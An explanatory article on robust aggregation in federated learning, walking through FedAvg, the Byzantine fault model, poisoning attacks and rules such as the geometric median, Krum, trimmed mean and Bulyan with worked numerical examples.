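# Robust aggregation in federated learning: defending safety-critical models against faulty and malicious participants

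## How federated learning works and why a plain average fails

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate holders keep to themselves. Each holder, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only an update, a list of numbers that records how the model's weights should change. The server combines the updates into one, applies it to the shared model and starts again. Robust aggregation is the study of how to combine the updates when some are wrong, because a machine broke or somebody wants the model to fail.

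McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train keyboard and photo models on what people typed and photographed without copying that data to a data centre. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes organisations, such as hospitals, that would all gain from a model trained on everyone's records but cannot share them for reasons of confidentiality or law. For vehicle makers, the volume of data matters as well. McMahan and colleagues thought the method best suited to data that is private or large compared with the model, that no public dataset can replace, and that comes with labels. Driving footage fits this description fairly well. Cameras record more than a car can cheaply upload, the footage shows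 people and number plates, and for some tasks the driver's own steering and braking can serve as the label.

Both industries build safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can injure or kill someone. Someone can die if a model misses a bleed on a brain scan or a pedestrian at dusk, and a flaw in a shared model reaches every hospital or car that runs it.

### One round of training

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD draws a small random batch of training examples and computes the gradient of the model's error on that batch. The gradient contains one number per weight, which is how steeply the error rises as that weight increases. SGD then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats with a fresh batch, often many thousands of times.

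Federated learning spreads this work over many machines. One round, in the template that Avent and colleagues give, runs as follows:

1. The server picks the clients for the round. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current weights and a training program.
3. Each client runs SGD on its own data, starting from those weights, and ends with slightly different ones. The difference is its update.
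4. The clients send in their updates, and the server combines them with an aggregation rule.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

On phones, a model typically needs between 500 and 10,000 such rounds, which take one to ten days.

The standard aggregation rule is an average. In Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced, a client with more data gets proportionally more weight. Suppose n clients take part, client i holds mᵢ examples, and together they hold M. If w is the current list of weights and uᵢ is client i's update, then

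new w = w + (m₁/M)·u₁ + (m₂/M)·u₂ + … + (mₙ/M)·uₙ

When every client takes one gradient step on all its data, the weighted average of their updates gives the same step as gradient descent on the pooled data. Letting clients take many steps before they report breaks this equivalence but saves communication, the scarce resource on a phone. In the Google experiments, it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

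Averaging neural networks can produce a bad model even when every participant is honest. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg relies on this second result, since all clients download the same model at the start of each round.

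The same paper lists clients that "send corrupted updates" as a practical issue but leaves them outside its scope. *BRFID* (2026), a paper on detecting intrusions into computer networks, points out that FedAvg, the standard procedure, still has no built-in way to detect, filter or discount a hostile update. *BRFID* aims to use federated learning where intruders, by definition, already control some of the participating machines.

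### Federations of institutions and federations of devices

How much one bad client matters depends on what the clients are. They are institutions in cross-silo federations and phones or other small devices in cross-device federations. The contrast below follows Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Hospitals, banks, regional data centres | Phones, sensors |
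| Typical number | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Participation | Most clients join every round | A client will probably join only once |
| Identity | The server knows each client by name | The server cannot address a particular client |
| Availability | Almost always online | At least 5% of clients fail or drop out in a round |

The number of institutions in a federation has no firm upper limit. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) put the limit at about a hundred in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. Hospital federations are among the smaller ones.

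Avent and colleagues observe that an attacker who controls a single client may be insignificant among millions of phones but can have enormous impact among a few institutions. One reason is that, in a federation of ten hospitals, each hospital contributes a tenth of an unweighted average. Another is that a hospital takes part in every round, so an attacker inside it can watch the shared model change and adjust the next update accordingly, whereas a phone may never take part again. One advantage of a small federation is that the server knows which institution sent each update and can keep a history.

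### The Byzantine fault model

The usual model of a misbehaving client comes from aviation. In 1973 NASA asked SRI, a research institute in California, to build an experimental computer that could control an aircraft's safety-critical functions, as SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance* recounts. The probability of failure had to be below one in a billion per hour over a ten-hour flight, according to *A case study* (2017). The project, which Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues describe in *SIFT*, raised a problem that applies well beyond aircraft. Computers built for reliability run the same calculation on several processors and take a majority vote. But a broken component can send different values to different processors, and then even the healthy processors disagree because they started from different inputs.

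*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger on whether to attack, although some of them are traitors who may do anything. If messages carry no unforgeable signature, the problem can be solved only when more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. It has no solution with three generals and one traitor, because a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat", cannot tell which of the two is lying.

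Only part of this problem applies to federated learning. Each client sends one update to one server, and the server sends every client the same model, so the clients do not need to agree among themselves and the two-thirds bound does not apply. This argument requires a trustworthy server, which most work on robust aggregation assumes. Another requirement from 1982 still applies, which is that a small number of traitors must not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues declined to define a bad plan, but they noted that a robust way of combining the generals' reports would meet the requirement, and gave majority voting as the example. Majority voting is enough for a choice between attack and retreat, but it is far from clear what a majority vote would be for a list of several million numbers.

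Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied the Byzantine fault model to SGD. Of n clients, up to f are Byzantine and may send any list of numbers. They know the aggregation rule, see the honest clients' updates before choosing their own, and can act together. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) assumes they have the same complete knowledge and applies the limit on faults to each round separately, so different machines may fail in different rounds.

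Few real faults are that bad, but assuming the worst lets one rule cover many kinds of fault. In a federation of three hospitals, one might have a software error that inverts the pixels of every scan, another an export script that swaps the labels "tumour" and "clear", and the third an intruder who writes the update by hand. The server receives only a list of numbers from each hospital, not the scans or labels. A rule that keeps its output close to the honest average whatever f of the lists contain covers all three cases, without anyone having to identify the fault first. Avent and colleagues expect accidents to be less damaging than attacks but potentially more common, and they note that a server cannot directly detect a fault such as inverted pixels.

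The Byzantine model is general enough to include attackers who read the other hospitals' updates and craft their own in response. A broken scanner cannot do this, so a defence built to withstand such attackers may give up accuracy for unnecessary protection. Avent and colleagues raise the possibility that the model is also too strong for clients who can only tamper with data, and that a more tailored rule would work better for them. In medicine, it also matters that the model does not clearly separate faulty updates from honest but unusual ones. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how data is spread among machines as one practical cause of Byzantine failures. A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals has a biased sample in this sense, but its update is honest and probably contains information the other members want.

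### Poisoned data, forged updates and manipulated inputs

Deliberate attacks on training come in two forms, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters directly, which in federated learning means sending a forged update. NIST describes model poisoning as most prevalent in federated learning and in supply-chain attacks, where a supplier adds malicious code to a model.

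Swapping labels is the simplest kind of data poisoning. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also describes attacks that leave every label correct but alter the examples too slightly for anyone to notice. In both cases, the client trains as usual and sends the resulting update. Data poisoning is therefore a special case of model poisoning, as Avent and colleagues point out. A rule that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands poisoned data, provided no more than f clients are affected. However, many more clients may be vulnerable to bad data than to forged updates. An intruder needs control of a hospital's training software to forge an update, but only needs access to its image archive to poison the data. In 2019, Avent and colleagues conjectured that forging updates is strictly more powerful than poisoning data, but they knew of no formal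 statement on the matter.

Aggregation rules act only during training, so they offer no direct protection against evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters the input to a finished model. NIST cites altered images that made vision systems read stop signs as speed-limit signs and caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. Federated learning may even make evasion easier, since every client receives a full copy of the model and can study it.

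### Why every fixed weighting fails

FedAvg has no defence against a single Byzantine client, and adjusting its weights does not help. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every rule that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero weights and adds them up:

F = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Let U be any output the attacker would like, and let client n be the Byzantine one. It sends

uₙ = (U − λ₁u₁ − … − λₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁) / λₙ

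Substituting this into the formula for F cancels the honest terms and leaves F = U. This covers both the plain mean, where every weight is 1/n, and FedAvg, where client i has weight mᵢ/M. A small weight gives no protection because the attacker divides by it, so a client with 1% of the weight sends numbers a hundred times larger. Setting the bad client's weight to zero would work, but only if the server knew which client was bad.

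With five clients and a model with a single weight, one extreme update can dominate the average. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, whose mean is 1.075. The fifth sends 100. The mean of all five is 104.3 divided by 5, or 20.86, so the model moves about nineteen times as far as the honest clients would have moved it. A client could send 100 by accident if its software skipped a scaling step.

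A deliberate attacker can do more damage with a smaller number. Sending −4.3 makes the mean exactly zero, and the model stops learning. Sending −9.3 makes the mean −1, and the model moves backwards almost as fast as the honest updates would have moved it forwards. The attacker doesn't need to see the other updates, although the proof assumes it can. An attacker who guesses that each of the others is about 1.0 would send −4.0 and bring the mean down to 0.06, which is close enough to zero for most purposes. In a larger federation, the attacker only needs a larger number. To cancel 999 honest clients with the same mean of 1.075, one client has to send about −1,074.

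It is sensible to discard a value of 100 when the others lie near 1, but a server that treats an update differently according to its value is no longer applying fixed weights. The difficulty is choosing a rule for doing this. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) mentions a server that ignores its clients and always outputs zero. No Byzantine client can affect that server, but it learns nothing. A useful rule has to take the five numbers above and produce a result near 1.075 without being told which one is bad, then do the same for millions of model weights at once. Rules that provably do this, under stated assumptions, date from 2017.

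## 2017 to 2018: the first aggregation rules with proofs

Long before federated learning existed, statisticians had good ways of averaging numbers when some of them are wrong. They compare these methods by breakdown point, the share of bad values at which an estimate can end up arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean, one bad value is enough. The median, the middle value after sorting, breaks down only when half the values are bad. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest, so it breaks down only when the bad share exceeds the share dropped at each end. No method can do better than half without outside information, because once half the values are bad, they can be mistaken for the honest ones.

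For the five updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100, whose plain average was 20.86, the median is 1.1. Dropping one value at each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the trimmed mean is 1.133. Both results are close to the honest mean of 1.075, although the trimmed mean discards the honest 0.9 along with the 100. Whatever the fifth client sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, and the trimmed mean between 1.0 and 1.133. If it sends −4.3, which brought the plain average to zero, both methods give 1.0.

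### From five numbers to millions of weights

Updates with millions of numbers have no natural order, so the server cannot simply pick the middle one. Taking the median of each weight separately avoids this problem but can discard useful updates. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean is one third in every position, but the median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change.

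The server could also look for the tightest cluster by examining every group of n − f updates and keeping the one with the smallest diameter. Blanchard and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation. With ten clients and f = 3 there are only 120 groups, but with a hundred clients and f = 30 there are about 3 × 10²⁵.

Training also runs for many rounds, which breaks the classical theorems' assumption that samples are independent. The weights in round 50 depend on every earlier output of the rule, including any malicious influence it failed to remove, and honest clients may reuse the same data each round. Chen, Su and Xu, in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, and Yin and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, avoided this problem by proving that the aggregate stays close to the true gradient for every possible setting of the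 weights at once, so the guarantee holds whichever weights the attackers steer the model towards.

### The geometric median

For single numbers, the median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the values. The geometric median extends this to lists. It is the point z that minimises

‖z − u₁‖ + ‖z − u₂‖ + … + ‖z − uₙ‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. If the distances in this sum were squared, the answer would be the mean. One can picture each update pulling z towards itself on a rope. With squared distances, the pull grows with distance, so one remote update can outweigh all the rest. With plain distances, every update pulls equally hard from wherever it is, and a minority cannot win.

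Chen, Su and Xu put a number on this. If every honest update lies within distance r of the true gradient, and a share a of the clients is Byzantine, the geometric median lies within

r · 2(1 − a)/(1 − 2a)

of the true gradient. That is 2.67r for one bad client in five and 6r for two in five, and it grows without limit as the bad share approaches half.

Their training method adds a step of averaging, which reduces noise:

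1. The server divides the n clients into b equal batches and averages the updates within each batch.
2. It computes the geometric median of the b averages.
3. It moves the model by that amount.

One Byzantine client ruins the average of its batch, so the number of batches, b, must be more than 2f to keep most batches free of Byzantine clients. Ten hospitals with f = 2 could form five batches of two, of which at most two would be bad. With five clients and f = 1, the only equal split that works is five batches of one. The result is then the geometric median of the individual updates, which for single numbers is the ordinary median, 1.1.

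With more batches, the method tolerates more Byzantine clients, but each average is noisier. If the model has d weights and all clients together hold M examples, the final error is of order √(df/M), compared with √(d/M) for the best possible method when there are no Byzantine clients. Tolerating f Byzantine clients therefore increases the error by at most a factor of √f. The proof applies only to strongly convex problems, whose error surface is a single bowl, and it requires each batch to hold more examples than the model has weights. Large neural networks usually meet neither condition.

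No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server has to approximate it. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) does this with a series of weighted averages, a method that goes back to Weiszfeld. The server sends the clients a guess z. Each client divides its usual weight by the distance from z to its own update, and the average under these new weights becomes the next guess. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero. Starting from the five updates' mean of 20.86, three passes give 6.89, 2.60 and 1.47, and further passes approach 1.1. Three passes were enough in the paper's experiments, but they require three times as much communication as FedAvg.

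Their version also works when the server sees only sums of updates, but the server must then trust each client to calculate its own weight correctly. A client may forge its update but must follow the protocol from then on, so the method does not cover fully Byzantine clients.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

The server could instead choose one of the updates it received, for instance the one with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule withstands one Byzantine client but fails against two. Suppose a sixth client, colluding with the one that sent 100, sends 20.86, the mean of the other five updates. This is also the mean of all six, and the mean always has the smallest total squared distance to the updates. The server therefore picks 20.86, the same bad result as plain averaging.

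Krum prevents this by counting only near neighbours. It takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, and in the conference version of the paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), Blanchard and colleagues argue that it is the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed SGD. The server

1. computes the squared distance between every pair of updates,
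2. gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and
3. applies the update with the lowest score, breaking ties by client number.

With n = 5 and f = 1, each update has two neighbours.

| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 (or 1.3) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
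| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.3 and 1.1 | about 19,523 |

The result is 1.0. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, so it needs at least five clients to tolerate one Byzantine client.

In this example, a false value close to the honest ones does more damage than an extreme one. If the attacker sends 100, the result is 7% below the honest mean. If the attacker sends 0.89, the honest value 0.9 gains a close neighbour and gets the lowest score, so the rule selects it and the result is 16% below the honest mean.

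Krum also follows only one client's update in each round, so it discards the rest and the noise in that update does not average out. It will seldom select an unusual client. Among the honest updates, 1.3 has by far the worst score, and it might well come from the children's hospital.

Multi-Krum reduces the waste by averaging several updates. In the original form, the server runs Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, then averages the winners. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for large n, provided enough updates remain at each step. With five clients, this version stops after one winner because the four remaining updates are too few for f = 1. A faster form computes the scores once and averages the k updates with the lowest scores. With k = n − f = 4, the average is (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3)/4 = 1.075, which equals the honest mean. Blanchard and colleagues left the proof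 for this form open, and researchers were still publishing bounds for Multi-Krum in 2026.

### The resilience condition behind Krum

Blanchard and colleagues also defined what a good rule should achieve. Let g be the true gradient, and suppose every honest update equals g plus random noise, drawn independently from the same distribution. Let F be the rule's output when up to f of the updates are arbitrary, and let E denote an average over the randomness. For an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, the rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if

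(i) ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0, and

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a fixed combination of the corresponding moments of honest updates.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. Condition (i) therefore requires the rule's average output to point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, so that the model's error tends to fall. Condition (ii) excludes rules whose output is usually sensible but occasionally enormous. Under standard assumptions about the error surface and the step size, training provably converges with any rule that meets both conditions.

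It is easy to show that Krum meets these conditions when the winner is honest. If a Byzantine update B wins, its score is no higher than that of any honest update. An honest update has n − 1 others around it and counts n − f − 2 of them as neighbours, which leaves f + 1 outside. Since only f clients are Byzantine, at least one update outside is honest, and it is at least as far away as any neighbour. Every distance in an honest update's score is therefore no greater than the distance between some pair of honest updates. This limits B's score too, and at least n − 2f − 2 of B's neighbours are honest, a number that is positive exactly when n > 2f + 2. B is therefore close to some honest updates, and its distance from g is limited by how far the honest updates spread, whatever the attackers do.

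How close is close enough depends on that spread. If each weight in an honest update varies around its true value with standard deviation σ, a typical honest update lies about √d·σ from g. The proof requires

η·√d·σ < ‖g‖, where η = √(2·(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)))

This condition requires honest updates to vary little compared with the size of the true gradient. For n = 5 and f = 1, η is 4.24. The four honest updates in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.17, and 4.24 × 0.17 = 0.72, which is less than 1.075, so they meet the condition. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, η is 6, so a typical honest update can differ from the true gradient by at most a sixth of the gradient's length. With a hundred clients, twenty of them Byzantine, the limit is about one thirty-sixth.

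This assumption mattered more than any other in later work. It becomes harder to satisfy as training succeeds, because the gradient shrinks near a good model while the noise remains. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem takes the model only to a region where the gradient is smaller than η·√d·σ, and that attackers can exploit the noise inside that region. Clients can reduce the noise by using larger batches, although halving it takes four times as many examples. They can also use momentum, a running average of their updates over past rounds. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) proved that momentum lowers the ratio of noise to gradient. Larger batches cannot remove the differences between one hospital's patients and another's, which Blanchard and colleagues' proof excludes by assuming that all honest updates come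 from the same distribution. In the best-known attacks of 2019, the malicious updates stayed within the spread of the honest ones.

### Median and trimmed mean, one weight at a time

Yin and colleagues applied the median or the trimmed mean to each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median works if fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, and it can be computed without knowing how many there are. The trimmed mean needs an upper limit on that number. The server has to drop at least one value at each end for every Byzantine client, but dropping too many wastes honest data.

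What they added was an analysis of how much accuracy these rules give up. Suppose each of n clients holds m examples from the same source. For strongly convex problems, and leaving out the number of weights and logarithmic factors, the distance between the learned weights and the best ones is of order

- (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm) for the trimmed mean,
- (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm) + 1/m for the median.

The term 1/√(nm) is ordinary sampling error, which remains even when every client is honest. Attackers add the term (f/n)/√m. One client's gradient is typically off by about 1/√m, and a fraction f/n of the clients can shift the median by about f/n times that amount. The extra 1/m arises because gradients are slightly skewed, so their median differs slightly from their mean. It stops mattering once each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients.

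Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can have an error of smaller order than (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm), so the order of the trimmed mean's error cannot be improved. The geometric median of batches has an attack term of √(f/n)/√m, which is larger than the trimmed mean's (f/n)/√m whenever some but not all clients are Byzantine. If one client in a hundred is Byzantine, the factor multiplying 1/√m is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

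The formulas suggest that the same data is safer in a few large clients than in many small ones. Suppose 100,000 examples are split evenly among clients, and a tenth of the clients are Byzantine. With ten hospitals of 10,000 examples each, sampling error is about 0.0032 and the attack term is 0.001, so the attackers add less error than sampling does. With 1,000 phones of 100 examples each, sampling error is the same, but the attack term rises to 0.01, and the median's extra term is also 0.01. These are only orders of magnitude, since the formulas omit constants, but the attack term clearly grows as the data is divided among more clients. The formulas don't account for how hard clients are to compromise, and one hospital in ten is easier to compromise than a hundred phones in a thousand only if hospitals are badly protected.

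The result is weaker for neural networks once the omitted number of weights, d, is taken into account. The theorem for the median holds only if the number of clients is at least four times the number of weights, multiplied by a logarithm. No hospital federation could meet that condition, even for a small network. The theorem for the trimmed mean doesn't require this, but its error limit grows in proportion to d. Yin and colleagues also extended both results to non-convex problems, but the extended theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point with a small gradient, not that it finds the best model.

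### One wrong weight in a million

Rules based on distance have a different problem in high dimensions. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of d weights, with standard deviation σ. Two honest updates are then about √2·√d·σ apart, because small differences in all the weights add up. The true mean is only about √d·σ from each honest update, so an attacker can start from the mean, add √d·σ to a single weight, and still be no farther from the honest updates than they are from one another. With a million weights and σ = 0.01, the attacker can shift one weight by 10, a thousand times its standard deviation, and Krum may well select that update.

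El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault pointed out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) that an attacker can use the leeway in each round to push the model towards a bad solution. The earlier proofs remain correct, because training still converges, but the error surface of a neural network has many low points, and some of them are useless.

Their remedy, Bulyan, first selects whole updates and then checks every weight:

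1. The server runs Krum, moves the winner to a selected set and repeats on the rest until it has selected n − 2f updates.
2. For each weight separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

The first step may keep an update that is extreme in a single weight, but the second step discards the extreme value. The three researchers proved that the attacker's leeway falls from order √d to order 1/√d.

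Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, which means at least seven clients even for f = 1, so five are too few. With five clients, the original procedure would have to run Krum a third time on only three updates, and Krum could not score them because each would have 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a slightly more cautious version that selects n − 2f − 2 updates and averages n − 4f − 2 values per weight. The second number is −1 for five clients and is positive only when n ≥ 4f + 3.

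Two more honest clients, sending 1.05 and 1.15, would bring the total to seven. In the cautious version, Krum selects 1.05, then 1.0, then 1.15. Their median is 1.05, and the server averages only the one value closest to it, so the result is 1.05, compared with a mean of 1.083 for the six honest updates.

With this protection, a small federation can tolerate fewer Byzantine clients. Among ten hospitals, the median can tolerate four and Krum three, but Bulyan only one. Bulyan also keeps Krum's requirement that honest updates vary little compared with the gradient, with the same constant η, according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*.

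The coordinate-wise median would discard a single weight shifted by 10, but attackers can shift every weight slightly, and a million small errors add up to a large one. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) calls the median and trimmed mean simple and fast but notes that their dependence on d, the number of weights, is not optimal. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if we assume only that honest gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, both rules have an error of order σ·√(d·f/n), while the best known rules reach σ·√(f/n). For a million weights, the difference is a factor of a thousand.

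The table sets out what each rule requires and what it costs the server in each round, leaving out constant factors.

| Rule | Condition | Server's work | Result for the five updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median of b batches | b > 2f | nd + fd·log³M | 1.1 |
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | n²(d + log n) | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, scored once, k = n − f | No proof in 2017 | n²(d + log n) | 1.075 |
| Coordinate-wise median | n > 2f | nd | 1.1 |
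| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | n > 2f | nd·log n | 1.133 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | n²d, if d is much larger than n | Needs seven clients |

The factor n² in Krum and Bulyan comes from comparing every pair of updates. Ten hospitals produce only 45 pairs, but ten thousand phones produce about 50 million, and each comparison covers every weight in the model.

### The first experiments

Yin and colleagues used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and split it at random into equal parts. The Byzantine machines followed the training procedure but used wrong labels, replacing every digit y with 9 − y, so that 0 became 9. Their updates therefore had moderate values that a simple check on size would not catch. In a separate experiment, the wrong labels were random, and each machine trained its own model to completion before the server combined the models once. The figures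 are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Model | Machines (Byzantine) | Mean, all honest | Mean, under attack | Median, under attack | Trimmed mean, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional neural network | 10 (1) | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, combined once | 10 (1) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | Not tested |

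With 40 machines and a simple model, both rules recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the attack. They did less well in the test with a neural network on ten machines, which is closer to a hospital federation. The error rate there was 5.7% with the mean and no attacker. Under attack, it was 12.6% with the median and 9.3% with the trimmed mean. Yin and colleagues did not run either rule without an attacker, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the bad machine and how much from replacing the mean.

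The experiments on Krum appeared in the conference version of its paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, and included runs with batches of three examples, comparisons of the error at round 500, and Multi-Krum with k = n − f. A reviewer of the paper wrote that Krum worked much better than averaging as the number of Byzantine workers grew, but objected that it slowed things down. The paper that introduced Bulyan showed that its attack on the earlier rules worked on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Training with Bulyan went about as well as training with honest updates alone, but needed larger batches.

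Pillutla and colleagues tested the geometric median on two tasks. The first was to recognise handwritten characters, with each of 1,000 writers as a client. The second was to predict the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, with each of 628 roles as a client. In one test, the corrupted clients sent values chosen to reverse the sign of the weighted average. FedAvg diverged in nearly every case, while the geometric median still converged. The geometric median's accuracy did not change when 1% of clients were corrupted.

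The other test more closely resembled an accidental fault. Corrupted clients trained on photographic negatives of the characters, much like the hospital whose software inverts every scan, or on text that ran backwards. The geometric median helped a simple linear model, but on both neural networks it did about as well as FedAvg, because the plain average had not failed badly enough for a robust rule to improve on it. The convergence proof would not cover a hospital federation because it assumes that all clients have similar data and, in the worked example where a quarter of clients are corrupted, requires about 700 clients in each round.

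## 2018 to 2021: attacks that look like honest updates

Every guarantee from 2017 and 2018 permits some error, which grows with the spread of the honest updates. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that attackers can exploit this by making small changes to every weight in each round, which can ruin a model or plant hidden behaviour in it. They observed that all earlier attacks and defences were based on the assumption that attackers needed large changes to do damage, which a robust rule would remove.

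### Small shifts in every weight

In this attack, the malicious clients all send the same update, which is the honest mean shifted by about one standard deviation in every weight. About one honest value in six lies farther out on the same side, so a trimmed mean cannot discard the false values without discarding honest ones too. If all clients draw their data from the same source, as the proofs assume, the malicious clients can estimate the honest mean and spread from their own data, without seeing anyone else's update.

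Krum may even select the false update over an honest one. Suppose 10 of 51 clients are malicious and all send the same false update. Measure squared distances in units of d·σ², where d is the number of weights and σ the standard deviation of each. Two honest updates are about 2 apart. The false update is also about 2 from each honest one, with 1 from the shift and 1 from the honest noise. Krum selects the update with the lowest sum of distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. An honest update scores about 78. The false update scores only about 30 × 2 = 60, because nine of its neighbours are identical copies at distance zero.

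Baruch and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When a fifth of the clients were malicious, it lost 28% of that accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. The loss under Krum left it about 20% accurate, compared with 10% for random guessing. With only 5% of clients malicious, the network still lost a third of its accuracy under Krum.

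Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation, the mean shifts by only 0.2 standard deviations. Averaging is still a poor defense, because a single extreme update can ruin the result. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first step discards honest updates, which can raise the share of false ones from 10 out of 51 to 10 out of 31.

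These results suggest that the main assumption of Krum's proof fails in practice, though they don't contradict the proof itself. With 51 clients, ten of them Byzantine, the constant η is about 20, so the proof requires a typical honest update to differ from the true gradient by less than a twentieth of the gradient's length. If that had been true on CIFAR-10, a shift of one standard deviation per weight would have changed the update by less than 5% and could hardly have disrupted training, so the noise in honest updates must have been much larger. Easier tasks have less noise. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's weights by one standard deviation, accuracy fell to 20.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST.

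### Close to the honest values but in the wrong direction

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, found a related weakness. Theorems about the median limit the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient, but they don't guarantee that the aggregate points in roughly the right direction, which training needs to make progress.

In an example with a single weight, three honest clients send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The five values in order are −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is −0.1. The honest mean is positive, so the server should lower the weight slightly, but using the median makes it raise the weight, which increases the error.

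The median returned a value that an honest client had sent, −0.1, which is only 0.2 from the honest mean of 0.1. By the usual measure that is a good result, since the plain average is −1.14, an error of 1.24. But the median's smaller error is still enough to reverse the sign of the update. The attackers didn't need extreme values to cause this. If both had sent −0.11, the median would still be −0.1, and a server looking for outliers would have found nothing unusual.

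More generally, let F be the aggregate and g the true gradient. If the error ‖F − g‖ is smaller than ‖g‖, the inner product ⟨F, g⟩ is positive and a small enough step reduces the model's loss. If the error can be larger than ‖g‖, a bound on it doesn't guarantee that F points in a direction that reduces the loss. An aggregate with a small error can therefore still fail to improve the model, especially late in training, when the gradient is small.

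Xie and colleagues proved that if Byzantine clients make up the largest possible minority, they can reverse the median's direction when every component of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). With 25 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, this threshold is 0.29σ. Blanchard and colleagues had included direction in their definition of resilience, but Krum meets that definition only when the noise is low enough.

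Krum rejects large reversed gradients but can select small ones. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.217, and three Byzantine clients send −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. A Byzantine update scores 0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244, while the best honest update, 0, scores 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1.

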